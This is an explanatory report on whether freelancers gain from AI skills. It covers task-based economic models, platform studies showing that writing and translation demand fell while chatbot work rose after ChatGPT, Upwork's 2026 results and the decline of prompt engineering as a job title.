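# Can workers gain from AI skills? Earnings and new service demand since ChatGPT

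## How AI can replace a task, raise its value or create a new one

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound in response to a request in ordinary language. It reached the general public on November 30, 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot running on a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to write and follow instructions). Much of what the software could do, such as drafting an article or translating a letter, was work that people did for a living. It also created new work, as businesses began to pay people to write instructions for it ("prompts"), build chatbots and correct its output.

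Both developments reached freelancers early, because they sell their work by the project or by the hour and a client who no longer needs it can stop ordering. The question is whether workers, especially freelancers, earn more if they adopt AI tools and sell services connected with AI. Economists already had a way to approach it, having spent decades studying the same question about looms, telephone exchanges and office computers.

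### Work as a set of tasks

A task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2026) describe a plumber who fixes pipes but also diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains things to customers. A machine usually takes over only some of these tasks, and the plumber's pay then depends on which tasks remain and how many other people can do them.

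The approach draws heavily on Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who wanted to know in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* why firms that bought computers also employed more graduates. Computers of the time followed explicit rules, so they called a task "routine" if a programmer could write down the rules for it, as with much of bookkeeping. A task was "nonroutine" if people could do it without being able to state the rules, as with driving through city traffic or persuading a customer. Computers substituted for workers by taking over routine tasks, which reduced demand for those workers' time. They also complemented workers who did nonroutine problem-solving and communication, because they made those tasks more valuable and so raised demand for the time of people who did them.

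Their formal model fits on one line. Output Q is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. Routine labour and computers simply add up inside the bracket, so firms use whichever costs less, and nobody can charge more for routine work than the price of computing, ρ. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket. When computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and each hour of nonroutine work has more to work with. If β is one half, the nonroutine wage comes to 1/(4ρ). Halve the price of computing, and routine pay halves while nonroutine pay doubles.

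American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this model fairly well. Routine labour declined from the 1970s on, mostly in industries that were computerizing fast. The decline was negligible in the 1960s, before computers were widely used. The model could explain about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

Language models, however, learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules for them. A chatbot can now form a persuasive argument on request, a task the 2003 paper classed as largely beyond computers. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the theory and evidence, concludes that the split between routine and nonroutine no longer separates the tasks AI can do from those it cannot. The algebra still holds, so a worker whose task sits inside the bracket with the machine competes with it on price,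 and a worker whose task multiplies the bracket gains when the machine gets cheaper. But it has become hard to know which case applies to a given worker.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In later versions of the model, firms choose between a worker and a machine for each task, rather than tasks falling into two fixed categories. Suppose a worker costs w an hour and completes a units of a task in that time, while a machine costs r an hour and completes m. The firm uses the machine if its cost per unit, r/m, is less than the worker's, w/a. A machine can therefore replace a worker on the same task. But workers and machines doing different tasks complement each other, because more welding, in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' example, does not make up for missing brakes when a product requires all its parts.

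Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used this framework to separate the ways in which technology changes the demand for labour. A stripped-down version needs only one identity:

total hours of paid work = hours of work per unit × units sold

A freelancer might spend ten hours on a market report, five of them drafting. If AI does the drafting, the report takes the freelancer five hours. This is the displacement effect, and it halves demand for the freelancer's time if orders stay the same. But the report is now cheaper to make, and if its price falls, clients may order more. This is the productivity effect. Orders would have to double to restore the original total hours. If clients worried about invented facts also want someone to check every source, and this takes an hour, the report needs six hours of human work and orders have to rise by only two thirds. Acemoglu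 and Restrepo call the contribution of such new tasks the reinstatement effect, because it puts people back into production.

Displacement can be severe where no other effect offsets it within the same job. When the American telephone monopoly AT&T introduced mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade in each city that made the change (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*). Economists also worry about a less dramatic case, "so-so automation", in which the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person. The worker still loses the task, but prices hardly fall, so customers order little more than before.

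New work may not arrive in time or in the right place. Economists use "new work" to mean tasks or job titles that did not exist before a technology or a new demand created them. *New Frontiers*, by Autor, Chin and colleagues, looked for its origins by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. New job titles tended to follow where patents resembled what an occupation produces, but not where they resembled the tasks its workers perform. The paper also found that automation's damage to labour demand grew over the four decades to 2018, while the boost from innovation related to what occupations produce did not. Autor and Thompson point out that the people who get the new work are usually not those who lost the old. Factory workers displaced by automation, for example, rarely became programmers. Similarly, well-paid chatbot projects help freelance translators only if translators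 can win them.

### One tool, opposite effects on two workers

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that which tasks a machine takes over matters at least as much as how many. Their main example is a pair of office jobs that computers transformed after 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock and computed prices. Software could take over much of the work in both jobs, so most theories would have implied similar outcomes for them.

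Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Software took over the simple parts of the accounting clerk's job and left the problem-solving, which fewer people could do. It also took over the inventory clerk's record-keeping and pricing, which needed training, and left the counting and stocking, which nearly anyone could do.

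To see whether this held more widely, Autor and Thompson scored every task in 303 occupations by the words in its official description. They treated uncommon words specific to one field, such as engineering or masonry, as a sign of expertise, then compared descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Where the required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread), wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall. The reverse happened where expertise fell.

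These are averages over occupations, so if the less skilled clerks leave, average pay goes up even if nobody gets a raise. The two researchers also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because faster clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. Still, it is difficult to explain why pay and numbers moved in opposite directions if all that matters is how much of a job a machine can do.

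The same capability in a tool can help one worker and hurt another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor and a professional skill for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads well gives the professor more time for research but replaces part of the work the assistant is paid to do. Basic coding is similarly a chore for senior programmers and a professional skill for junior ones. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give a similar example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed the word processor but resisted AI, going on strike in 2023. Both tools save labour, but the word processor did not invent stories, which is the work studios pay screenwriters to do.

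Some tools fall in between because they let less experienced people do work that used to require an expert. The pulse oximeter, a small clip-on sensor, let medical technicians read a patient's blood oxygen without a laboratory. Acemoglu and colleagues call these technologies "expertise-leveling". Newcomers gain, and existing experts lose unless they can move on to harder cases. A chatbot that helps a mediocre writer produce decent copy has the same two effects, so some people may end up worse off even if they use it daily.

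### When a skill earns extra pay

Knowing how to use AI can be useful without raising a worker's pay, because pay also depends on how many people can do the work. In figures from Acemoglu and colleagues, school crossing guards, who protect children's lives, typically earn around $40,000 a year, while air traffic controllers, who do something comparable for aircraft, earn about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, but a controller needs years of classroom training and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

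Expertise therefore commands a high price only if it is both scarce and necessary for producing something that people will pay for. A necessary skill that every worker has earns the ordinary wage. New work does not pay well just because it is new. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because people could learn the work quickly. Data science was just as new but took long training, and the 246,000 data scientists working in the United States in 2024 had median earnings of $113,000.

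Skill with an AI tool stops being necessary if the tool improves so much that clients can get the same result on their own, and it stops being scarce once enough freelancers have learned it. Until either happens, the extra pay it earns is a scarcity premium. In their study of new work, Autor and colleagues found that such premiums shrink as a kind of work ages. A freelancer who hears that "AI skills" pay well would benefit from asking how long the people earning that money took to learn what they know.

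### One writer adopts, then every writer

What happens to the gains from working faster also depends on scarcity. A writer who sells 20 articles a week at $100 each earns $2,000. If AI doubles the number of articles she can write in an hour and only she has the tool, her extra articles are too few to change the market price. She can then sell 40 articles a week and earn $4,000, provided she finds enough orders.

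Suppose instead that every writer adopts it, and that the number of writers and their working hours stay the same. There are now twice as many articles for sale, and the price must fall until clients want them all. How far depends on the elasticity of demand, e: the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, the quantity bought is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price. For the quantity to double, the price has to fall from $100 to 100 × 2^(−1/e) dollars. Each writer sells 40 articles at that price, which gives weekly earnings of

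2000 × 2^(1 − 1/e)

With e = 0.5, clients do not want many more articles even when they get much cheaper, and writers' earnings fall by half. With e = 1, clients get all the benefit. Writers keep some of it only when e is above 1.

| Elasticity of demand | Price per article | Weekly earnings if every writer adopts | Weekly earnings of one writer who does not | Weekly earnings of adopters if clients also halve their demand |
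|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $25 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
| 1 | $50 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | about $71 | about $2,830 | about $1,410 | $2,000 |

The price column applies before clients cut back. In the fourth column, a writer who refuses the tool still sells 20 articles at the new low price, and earns half of what adopters earn in every row. Each writer is therefore better off adopting, whatever the others do, but in the top row they all end up poorer than they began. A survey taken afterwards would find AI users earning twice as much as non-users in all three markets, including the one where the tool had cut everybody's income, so a pay gap between the two groups doesn't show whether users are better off than before.

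Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about electricians with better cable strippers: if the price of installing cable falls faster than output rises, the installers earn less. Writers face a further problem, which is that their clients can buy the tool too. Suppose that at any given price clients now order only a fraction k of what they used to order, because they write the rest themselves. Economists call this an inward shift of demand. Weekly earnings become

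2000 × 2^(1 − 1/e) × k^(1/e)

The last column of the table shows the result for k = 0.5. Losing half the demand cancels the whole gain, even with an elasticity of 2. In general, writers gain only if k stays above 2^(1 − e).

Something like this seems to have happened to real writers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, found that content writing made up 14.5 percent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but only about 1.3 percent of job posts on Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. The obvious explanation is that former clients are now doing their own writing with ChatGPT, but the two sets of data cannot prove this because they do not track the same people.

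The example leaves out writers who quit when prices fall, which supports the price for those who stay, and writers who enter because the tool has made the work easier. Ride-hailing apps made it easier to become a taxi driver, because drivers no longer needed to know the streets or own an expensive licence plate. The number of American taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, and their earnings fell relative to the average. The example also ignores differences between articles, although clients may treat writers as more interchangeable and choose by price as passable articles become easier to produce, a process known as commoditization. Doubling output is also a generous assumption for the tools that researchers have tested. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in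 real workplaces, from models that are now well behind the best. If every writer's productivity rose by 25 percent, weekly earnings would be $1,600, $2,000 and about $2,240 in the three rows.

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) models competing freelancers whose profits can rise and then fall as AI improves, because better AI lowers the cost of doing a job but also shrinks the market for it. In the textbook version of such a model, a freelancer's profit grows with the gap between the most that any client would pay and the cost of the work. Suppose the top price is $100 and the cost is $60. An early tool cuts the cost to $40 and the top price to $90, so the gap widens from $40 to $50. A later tool cuts the cost to $35 and the top price to $70, so the gap shrinks to $35. Qiao and colleagues call the early period a honeymoon phase and the later one a substitution phase, and each occupation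 reaches the inflection point between them at its own time. If they are right, the fact that a freelancer benefited from last year's tool is poor evidence that next year's will help too.

### What freelance platforms can show

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from online freelance platforms. A client posts a job with a description and either a fixed budget or an hourly rate. Freelancers apply or bid, and the client chooses among them using their profiles and reviews from earlier clients. The platform handles the contract and payment and keeps a record of everything. Qiao and colleagues studied a platform that connects freelancers and clients in more than 180 countries.

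Online freelance markets react quickly. Contracts are short, so a client who wants fewer translations can buy fewer without dismissing anyone. Clients can also post a kind of job that has no official name yet, or buy one piece of a larger role, long before a company would create a permanent position for it. The markets' records show what work each person did each month and what they were paid, which few government statistics do.

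The same features make platforms unrepresentative of work in general. All the work on them is remote and digital, much of it in small pieces, and freelancers lack the long contracts that protect many employees from a sudden fall in demand. Platform records also omit the work freelancers do for good clients they take elsewhere. Chin and colleagues say that neither their Upwork data nor their ChatGPT data represent the labour market as a whole. A large fall in freelance writing may be an early sign of what will happen to salaried writers, or it may stay confined to writing that people buy by the piece.

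Translation jobs could have fallen after November 2022 for reasons other than ChatGPT, since the whole economy was changing too. Researchers usually address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the new technology affects strongly with the change over the same period in a group that it affects less. Suppose translators averaged ten jobs a month before ChatGPT and seven after, while video editors went from ten to nine. The estimated effect on translators is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 jobs a month. Qiao and colleagues applied this method to records from May 2022 to October 2023 and found that work and earnings fell for translators and rose for web developers.

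The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike if ChatGPT had never appeared, which nobody can observe. The estimate will also be wrong if ChatGPT also affects the comparison group. For example, if translators who lost work turned to video editing, they would take jobs from video editors, and the estimate would understate the damage to translation.

Many researchers identify strongly affected groups by their AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. The score does not measure whether freelancers or their clients actually use the tools. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how ChatGPT affected translators as a group, but not how much an individual translator would gain by using ChatGPT.

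Measuring how AI adoption affects earnings requires comparing people who took up AI with people who did not, but the two groups already differed, a problem known as selection. If freelancers who adopt AI were earning $50 an hour beforehand and the rest $30, a later comparison will show a $20 gap even if the tool is worthless. Following the same people over time removes differences that never change, such as a good education, but not those that change at the moment of adoption. A freelancer may learn the tool because business is booming or because orders have dried up. Freelancers who quit also drop out of the data, and they are not a random sample. Qiao and colleagues found, to their surprise, that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the platform than less experienced ones. If those who left were also better paid, average earnings would fall even if no remaining translator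 earned less.

Randomly assigning the tool in an experiment removes selection bias. But most such experiments measure how fast or how well people work, and more than 70 percent of those in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' review used simple, well-defined tasks. Even an experiment that measured pay would normally give the tool to a small number of people in a large market, so its result would correspond to the lone writer's $4,000.

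## Which freelance skills lost and gained demand after ChatGPT

Counting job posts is a fairly direct way to measure demand, because a post shows what a client wants before any freelancer has replied. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) made an unusually detailed count in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, using more than three million posts from a large global platform that asked to remain anonymous. They compared demand from September 2021 up to the launch of ChatGPT with demand over the following nine months.

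### Sorting posts into 116 kinds of work

Clients on the platform tag each post with the skills they need, usually three to eight. Counting tags would be misleading because the platform renames them. For example, "news writing style" was gone by 2023, while "news writing" first appeared in 2022. Teutloff and colleagues therefore grouped posts by the meaning of their tags. They used a language model to turn each list of tags into 384 numbers, so that lists with similar meanings had similar numbers. A second program then found 286 clusters of posts with similar numbers. The researchers later merged these into 116 because some of the smaller clusters vanished whenever the platform renamed a tag.

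They gave each cluster one of three labels, based on what a language model could do in November 2022. A cluster is substitutable if a non-expert could use the model to do the work about as well as an expert. It is complementary if a non-expert using the model would do much worse work than an expert, but an expert could use it to finish in half the time or less. It is unaffected if the model would cut an expert's time by less than half.

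Two of the researchers labelled all the clusters by hand, but many involved fields they did not know well. They picked out 55 labels they were confident about, used these to refine their instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and had the model label the full set. Then they reviewed its labels and overruled those they found unconvincing. They classed 12 clusters as substitutable, mostly writing and translation, 59 as complementary, many of them in programming, and 45 as unaffected. The unaffected clusters included much of graphic design, since ChatGPT could not produce images when it came out. Based on average cluster size, substitutable work made up about 11 percent of weekly posts, complementary work 41 percent and unaffected work 48 percent.

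### Writing and translation fell, chatbot work nearly tripled

Teutloff and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with the unaffected clusters as the comparison group. They estimated that substitutable clusters had 24 percent fewer posts than they would have had if they had followed the same trend as the unaffected clusters (δ = −0.28 on a logarithmic scale, converted to a percentage change with 100 × (e^δ − 1)).

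Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by about 11 percent. The 24 percent estimate is relative to unaffected clusters, which grew by 17 percent after the launch, so substitutable ones ended up at 1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89 of their earlier level. (The paper reports a 7 percent fall because it subtracts 17 from 24 instead of multiplying.) More than half of the estimated loss is growth that writers and translators missed out on, rather than work they used to have.

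The table gives both comparisons for all posts and for posts whose clients were willing to hire a cheap, inexperienced freelancer. Its figures come from applying the same formula to the study's estimates.

| Type of work | All posts, relative to unaffected work | All posts, relative to before ChatGPT | Novice posts, relative to unaffected work | Novice posts, relative to before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
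| Substitutable | −24% | −11% | −17% | +11% |
| Complementary | −5% (not statistically significant) | +12% | −15% | +14% |
| Unaffected | – | +17% | – | +34% |

Within the substitutable group, most of the larger falls in demand were between 20 and 50 percent relative to the trend in unaffected work. Demand for blog writing, the largest cluster, fell by 20 percent, and demand for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent. The largest falls were in two kinds of formulaic writing, texts about real estate (52 percent) and "About us" pages for company websites (59 percent). Demand held up better for translation from or into Arabic and Hebrew, and for fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos. This fits the abilities of language models at the time, which performed better in widely used Western languages.

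In the complementary group, demand for building AI-powered chatbots rose by 179 percent. Demand for machine learning skills grew by 24 or 29 percent (the paper gives both figures), and posts for finding sales leads also increased. But other complementary clusters shrank, including web programming in JavaScript, HTML and CSS, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The estimates for single clusters are less reliable than the averages. Some clusters were already growing or shrinking faster than the comparison group before November 2022, and among 71 clusters, a few large changes will occur by chance. The researchers advise looking only at the top and bottom of the ranking. To check the averages, they applied the same method to May 30, 2022, when nothing relevant had happened, and found no effect.

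Freelancers in substitutable fields also faced more competition. Applicants per post rose by about 22 percent relative to unaffected work, almost entirely because there were fewer posts for the same number of applicants. Clients' budgets for substitutable work fell by an estimated 12 percent or so, just short of statistical significance. Teutloff and colleagues conclude that clients did not cut their budgets, but a moderate cut remains quite possible. They had no data on what clients eventually paid.

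### Short jobs and beginners

The fall in substitutable work was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less, which made up about half of the posts. These fell by 25 percent relative to unaffected work. The estimated declines were 13 percent for jobs of three to nine weeks, 11 percent for nine to eighteen weeks and 6 percent for longer jobs of up to a year, but none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. A chatbot can easily write a single product description, but a client who hires a writer for six months probably also wants someone to decide what to write and to deal with colleagues.

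In complementary work, where experts could use AI to work faster, demand for novices fell by 15 percent relative to unaffected work, while demand for intermediate and veteran freelancers barely changed. The decline in demand for novices that Teutloff and colleagues describe is only relative. As the table shows, posts open to novices became more common in all three groups after the launch, but they grew by only 14 percent in complementary work, compared with 34 percent in unaffected work.

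Even a slower rise is surprising, because experiments have tended to find that AI tools help inexperienced workers most. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies gave the tools to their own junior staff, who then did work that would otherwise have gone to junior freelancers. They cannot confirm this because their data cover only the platform.

### Did the labels decide the result?

The researchers may have built their result into the labels. If they called a skill substitutable because they knew that demand for it had collapsed, their finding that substitutable skills lost demand would be circular. They labelled the skills in 2024, when the decline of freelance writing was already well known, and GPT-4o had learned from text written after ChatGPT's launch. GPT-4o agreed with 93 percent of the 55 human labels, but this offers little reassurance because the researchers had chosen those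 clusters for being sure of them, and used the same ones to improve GPT-4o's instructions and to score its labels.

But the labels do not affect how many posts each cluster received. Without the labels, a ranking of the affected clusters by change in demand still has "About us" pages at the bottom and chatbots at the top. The labels affect this ranking only through the unaffected group, which sets the baseline. Teutloff and colleagues removed all graphic design from that group because image generators had probably affected it, and the averages barely changed. They also shuffled the labels at random many times and found that the gap for substitutable work was unlikely to arise by chance, though this test does not rule out hindsight in the labelling.

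The objection is stronger against the word "complementary". In the study, the word means only that an expert can finish the work much faster, not that demand for the expert's time rises. Paid hours would have risen only if posts in these clusters had more than doubled, and posts did not even keep up with those for unaffected work. An expert who charges a fixed price might still earn more per hour, but the number of posts doesn't measure hourly earnings. The gain for chatbot developers is better described as new work. It came mainly from businesses wanting a new product that contained a language model, and it would have happened even if the developers had saved no time.

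Demirci, Hannane and Zhu grouped skills differently in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2023), classifying both coding and writing as automation-prone. Job posts for this group fell by 21 percent relative to posts for work that depends more on manual effort, and posts for making images fell by 17 percent after the release of image generators. Writers are therefore in the losing group in both studies, while programmers are in the losing group in this one and the complementary group in the other.

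### What individual writers lost

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare those offering writing, proofreading and copyediting with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT launched, the writers and editors' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses, 2.1 percent of jobs and 5.2 percent of earnings, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

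These losses are much smaller than the 24 percent fall in posts, partly because of how the researchers measured them. Most freelancers in the sample started no job in most months. Since zero has no logarithm, Hui and colleagues used a similar function that allows zeros (the inverse hyperbolic sine), but with so many zeros its results can be far from ordinary percentages. Their more detailed estimates point to a larger loss. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth of its earlier level, and writers who found work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these declines imply that the average number of jobs probably fell by about 14 percent (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86).

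Even this estimate may be too low, because Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023, so writers who had closed their accounts by then are missing. It could also be too high, because the data did not cover work outside Upwork, where some writers may have made up for their losses.

Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality in several ways, including past earnings, success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found no sign that it protected them. If anything, top freelancers lost more. Weaker writers may have used ChatGPT to catch up, or clients may have been more eager to replace expensive writers than cheap ones. The researchers could not tell, because they did not know who used AI. Teutloff and colleagues grouped freelancers by the experience that clients asked for, and found falls in substitutable work of 17 percent for novices, 24 percent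 for intermediate freelancers and 26 percent for veterans. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a press release about that study, says that experienced workers were hit hardest, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

### How much new work there was

Growth in chatbot and machine learning work probably did not make up for the fall in substitutable work, even though demand for chatbot work nearly tripled. The 12 substitutable clusters received about 4,800 posts a week in total, so a 24 percent shortfall is more than 1,000 posts a week. Teutloff and colleagues do not report the chatbot cluster's size. If it started at the median for complementary work, 185 posts a week, a 179 percent rise would add about 330. It probably started smaller, because few businesses were commissioning chatbots before ChatGPT. A machine learning cluster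 that started at 185 posts a week and grew by a quarter would add only about 45 more.

Demirci and colleagues looked for new demand directly and found 903 posts that asked for skill with ChatGPT. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) report a larger count in *The Invisible Hand*. They collected 1.8 million posts from Freelancer.com between January 2022 and April 2024 and searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Midjourney" and "Llama". At least one term appeared in 16,277 posts published after ChatGPT's launch, or 1.7 percent of the posts from that period.

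Posts involving generative AI rose from an average of 15.3 a day before ChatGPT's launch to 28.8 after it, an increase of about 14 a day. Over the same period, the platform's total fell from about 2,620 posts a day to about 1,890, which means all other posts fell by around 750 a day.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from a difference-in-differences model that ChatGPT caused an extra 749.5 generative AI posts a day. This cannot be right, because there were fewer than 30 such posts a day in total. The model compared AI work with all other work on the platform, which shrank by 750 posts a day, and that decline showed up in the estimate as a gain for AI work. ChatGPT cannot be blamed for the whole decline either, since demand for freelancers could have fallen for many other reasons after the pandemic.

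Not all of the 16,277 posts were for new kinds of work. Among posts that involved ChatGPT, about half were for building it into software. Another 27 percent were for using it to produce content that people used to write themselves. When a client orders a blog post written with ChatGPT, only the method is new, and the order may well replace one for an ordinary blog post.

The median minimum budget for AI posts was 1.42 times that of other posts. This is a raw comparison, and about 70 percent of the AI posts were in software and IT, which may explain much of the gap. AI posts also attracted 1.88 times as many bids, so each bidder had a smaller chance of winning. Freelancers who bid on at least one AI job had approached about 490 employers on average, compared with about 10 for other bidders. This is partly because people who bid on more jobs are more likely to have bid on an AI job, but it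 still suggests that established freelancers were the main competitors for the new work.

Total posts grew after ChatGPT's launch on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, and the Complexity Science Hub's press release cites this growth as evidence that ChatGPT is no great job killer. But the largest part of the growth was in unaffected work, which the study assumes ChatGPT did not influence, so ChatGPT can hardly have caused it. On Freelancer.com, total posts fell.

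These studies all cover an early period. Hui and colleagues' data end five months after ChatGPT's launch, Teutloff and colleagues' after nine months, and Zhu and colleagues' after less than a year and a half. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and his co-authors note that the losses were still growing when their data ended. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's.

### Upwork's figures for 2026

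More recent figures come from Upwork's quarterly results. Upwork (2026) reported that clients bought work worth a total of $966.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, 3.6 percent less than a year earlier. The number of active clients fell by 4 percent to 763,000, while average annual spending per client rose by 5 percent to $5,230.

The decline was faster in the third quarter. Upwork (2026) reported $914 million, about 10 percent less than the $1.02 billion that Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) lists for the same quarter of 2025. Spending per client rose again, by 8 percent to $5,418, which the company attributed to busier existing clients and a shift towards more valuable work.

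Average spending per client may also have risen because small clients are leaving. The published totals imply that Upwork had roughly 717,000 active clients at the end of September 2026, down from the 794,000 that Upwork (2025) reported a year earlier. If the missing 77,000 had each been spending about $1,500 a year, their departure alone would have raised the average to $5,418. Departures and higher spending by the remaining clients probably both contributed, but a rising average alone is not evidence that any client is buying more.

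Upwork also reports sales of AI work, which the table compares with the rest of its business. The changes are relative to the same quarter of 2025, and most are calculated from rounded figures.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All work | $966 million, down $36 million | $914 million, down about $106 million |
| Work that Upwork counts as AI | about $83 million, up about $15 million | $112 million, up about $40 million |
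| Everything else | down about $51 million | down about $146 million |

In both quarters, growth in AI work offset a little over a quarter of the decline in all other work. That is a much larger share than on Freelancer.com in 2023, though this figure compares dollars rather than posts and covers a broader range of AI work.

The two columns measure AI work differently. The second-quarter figure is for "AI-related work", whose annual growth slowed from 53 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to a little over 22 percent in the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, Upwork's executives instead highlighted sales by "AI-skilled talent", which grew by 55 percent. The name suggests that this category groups sales by the freelancer's skills rather than by the type of project. If so, a web developer who adds AI to her skills could move her existing income into the category, and the jump from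 22 to 55 percent would not mean that growth had recovered.

### The disappearance of small contracts

According to MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Upwork chief executive Hayden Brown told investors that AI was replacing simple tasks faster than before, and that this was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In the third quarter, average value per contract rose by 9 percent while total value fell by about 10 percent, which implies that the number of contracts fell by about 17 percent (0.90 / 1.09 ≈ 0.83). Contracts worth $100,000 or more increased by 7 percent.

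Teutloff and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, when demand fell most for the shortest jobs. This doesn't mean big projects are safe, because some of the shift could come from clients combining several small orders into one, and Upwork has been pursuing larger customers.

The company used a language model to estimate how much of its business AI might replace, judging individual tasks rather than whole jobs. In May 2026 it put the share at about 10 percent, down from 11 percent a year earlier, and presented the decline as good news. But the share would also fall if clients had stopped buying the work that AI might replace. By August, Brown was telling analysts that this part of the business was shrinking faster than expected, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*.

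The estimate does not fit easily with the third-quarter results. Eleven percent of the work sold in the third quarter of 2025 comes to about $112 million, so even if all of it had vanished, this would not account for a fall of $146 million outside AI work. Either the model's label is too narrow or something else is also reducing demand. (Some of the $146 million may also be work that moved into the AI category when freelancers updated their skills.)

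In May, Upwork blamed its falling sales on war, tariffs, energy prices and high interest rates as well as AI, and in August it added that changes to Google search were sending it fewer new clients. These other explanations are plausible, though a company has reasons to prefer temporary causes, and Upwork has published nothing that separates their effects from those of AI. The causes can also combine, since some small businesses apparently turned to AI tools because they were short of money.

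Job posts are becoming a less reliable way to count AI work. PYMNTS reports that nearly half of the freelancers in a recent Upwork survey had used AI in their latest project or worked on something that involved it, while only 16 percent of job posts mentioned it. Brown says this is because clients increasingly take AI for granted.

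## Prompt engineering: from job title to common skill

Prompt engineering was the first new occupation that ChatGPT made famous, and within about two years the business press had declared it obsolete. A prompt engineer wrote and tested the instructions that a company's software sent to a language model. For example, to get a model to sort customer complaints by department, a prompt engineer might write an instruction, run it on 200 old complaints and look at the ones that went to the wrong department. They would then reword the instruction or add examples, and repeat the test until few errors were left. Some techniques, such as telling the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), worked for many tasks.

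Early models often misunderstood what users wanted, which made prompt engineering worth paying for. But *Algorithm Whisperers*, an early article about the job from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warned that prompt engineers might become obsolete, as elevator operators had, and advised them to learn to code. It also mentioned research from 2021 in which some prompts containing nonsense phrases worked as well as carefully worded ones.

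### High salaries, few vacancies

In 2023, people heard that prompt engineers could earn $200,000 without knowing how to code, as Fore recalls in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (2025). People Matters, a human resources publication, puts the highest salaries above $300,000. These figures describe the best offers, not typical pay. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) cites a British job advertisement from July 2024. The government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, offered £65,000 to £135,000 for a senior prompt engineer who could draw out the systems' capabilities and improve the software that lets them act as agents. This work would be hard to do without a technical background.

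Job seekers' interest in prompt engineering roles peaked in April 2023. Searches for them on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million American searches in January to 144 per million in April, or about one in 7,000, then settled at 20 to 30 per million, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the technology site Salesforce Ben. These figures don't show how many employers were offering such jobs.

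Crouse's *Forget Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that by late April 2025 the Journal was calling the job "basically obsolete". Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* cites a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, in which prompt engineer came second from last among the new roles companies were considering. There is little sign that employers ever hired prompt engineers in large numbers, though the word "obsolete" suggests they did. Allison Shrivastava, an Indeed economist quoted by TechSpot, said employers rarely used the title and usually made prompting part of another role.

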